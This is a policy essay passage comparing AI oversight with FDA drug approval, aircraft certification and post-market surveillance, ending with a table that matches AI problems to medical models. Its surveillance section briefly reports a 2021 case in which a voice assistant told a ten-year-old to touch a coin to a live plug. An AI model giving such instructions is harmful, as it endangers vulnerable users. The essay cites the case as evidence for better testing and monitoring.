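The United States developed this system in response to drug disasters. After the sulfanilamide deaths, a 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety and gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug. A 1962 law, passed after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, extended the deadline to 180 days and required trials to test whether a drug works. The FDA now takes six to ten months to review a new drug, after years of trials.

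Many people have suggested something similar for AI. A 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, included in a collection by the AI Now Institute, cites a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported approving certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, described a possible order under which AI models would reach the public after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

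The order that followed in June was much weaker. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model, but the final version cut this to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). President Trump had worried that the draft would hold American companies back in the race with China. The final order gives the government half the time the FDA had in 1938 and no power to reject a model.

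*Certified Safe* sets out a full approval system. Despite the FDA's fame, its main model is the way American regulators certify new aircraft:

1. A company that plans to train a model above a set amount of computing power applies for permission, describing the model, its expected abilities and its security.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment for each.
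3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its release and for later monitoring.

This would prevent the developer from deciding alone, cover use inside the company, and let a regulator order a recall. Drug companies usually recall dangerous drugs voluntarily because they fear damage to their reputations and finances, but *Certified Safe* suggests that an AI company might gain by keeping an unsafe model available.

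The second step, the list of requirements, is the weakest. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines the pitfalls of approval for frontier models, and *Certified Safe* cites it on the difficulty of completing the list when the risks are new. A regulator that doesn't know what to test for is in much the same position as the developer. The FDA can also judge a drug against a stated use, such as treating schizophrenia, but a general-purpose model isn't limited to one use. Regulators could approve particular uses instead, as Utah does with acne prescriptions, but that would leave most of what people do with a chatbot unexamined.

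Deciding which models need approval is also hard. *Certified Safe* would use computing power as a filter, yet it notes that a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021 did worse on a standard test than a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023. Ansari adds that a model given more time on each task might match one trained with 100 times as much computing power. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year.

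Another serious objection is that review would be too slow. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, three to five newer Opus models would be ready by the end of a six-to-ten-month review. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* rejects the whole approach and favours a "try-first" policy that treats AI as an opportunity to seize. Delay does have drawbacks, but "try first" is a poor policy for irreversible harms. A regulator could also approve a family of similar models together and save its longest reviews for large changes.

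The Cato Institute, which usually opposes heavy regulation, criticises the White House's case-by-case vetting of AI models for lacking due process, predictability and proper oversight by Congress. It compares this vetting unfavourably with an established approval process, where decisions at least have to rest on technical grounds tied to specific risks. It also wants officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal. Companies can prepare for a strict published rule much more easily than for an unpublished one.

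### Watching products already in use

Approval can't catch everything, so after a drug goes on sale, regulators keep collecting reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies, and analysts look for patterns. Williams and Scurrell call this the closest analogue for tracking AI harms that depend on a person's age and stage of life, which often build up over months.

They also think developers test with a typical adult in mind. In 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult tester would see the danger and might never think to check whether a child would. Drug trials have the same weakness when they leave out children or older people, and reports from ordinary use help supply the missing evidence.

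*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes a similar system for AI, in which developers and users would report harmful events. Such reports can also improve the next round of testing. According to *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), an FDA database showed that some medical devices had failed in ways linked to race, which led to new guidance on whom to include in earlier trials.

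Drug surveillance works partly because the drug stays the same for decades and people know they took it. Reports about AI would have to follow a product or a family of models across successive versions. Monitoring of AI is poor even in medicine. Williams and Scurrell cite a study in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

Drug and AI companies also differ in how much they spend on safety. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a blog post, estimates that drug companies spend 50% to 90% of their development budgets on quality and safety, while AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage. The drug figure includes clinical trials, which also test whether a drug works, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Drug companies spend this much largely because they can't sell a drug without evidence that it is safe and works.

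*Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) argues that OpenAI released ChatGPT without the safety testing it needed, and that developers should now stress-test both existing models and new ones before release. Such testing would help with harms to users in distress, since clinicians know how to simulate that distress, but much less with harms to people outside the conversation.

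### Which model fits which problem

The table matches each problem with the medical model that fits it best. The ratings are an interpretation.

| AI problem | Best medical model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Giving more people a familiar kind of model | "Start low, go slow" | Fair, because the safe range is only partly known |
| A new model whose effects nobody knows | First-in-human trials | Good for fast, common harms; poor for rare ones |
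| A large jump between versions | First-in-human trials | Fair, if someone recognises the jump |
| Use inside the company before release | Permission before the first trial | Fair, if the regulator knows about the use |
| A developer judging its own product | Drug approval | Good on who decides; weak on what to test |
| Harm that builds up over months | Surveillance after approval | Fair, if it follows successive versions |
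| Users who depend on a model being retired | Tapering | Fair, unless the model is too dangerous to keep |
| Harm to people who never used the product | None | Antibiotic restrictions come closest |
| Attackers who adapt and wait | None | Bacterial resistance is similar, but bacteria don't plan |
| Open weights already published | None | A tested start helps, but a recall can't work |
| Effects that appear only when nearly everyone has the capability | None | No early group can show them |
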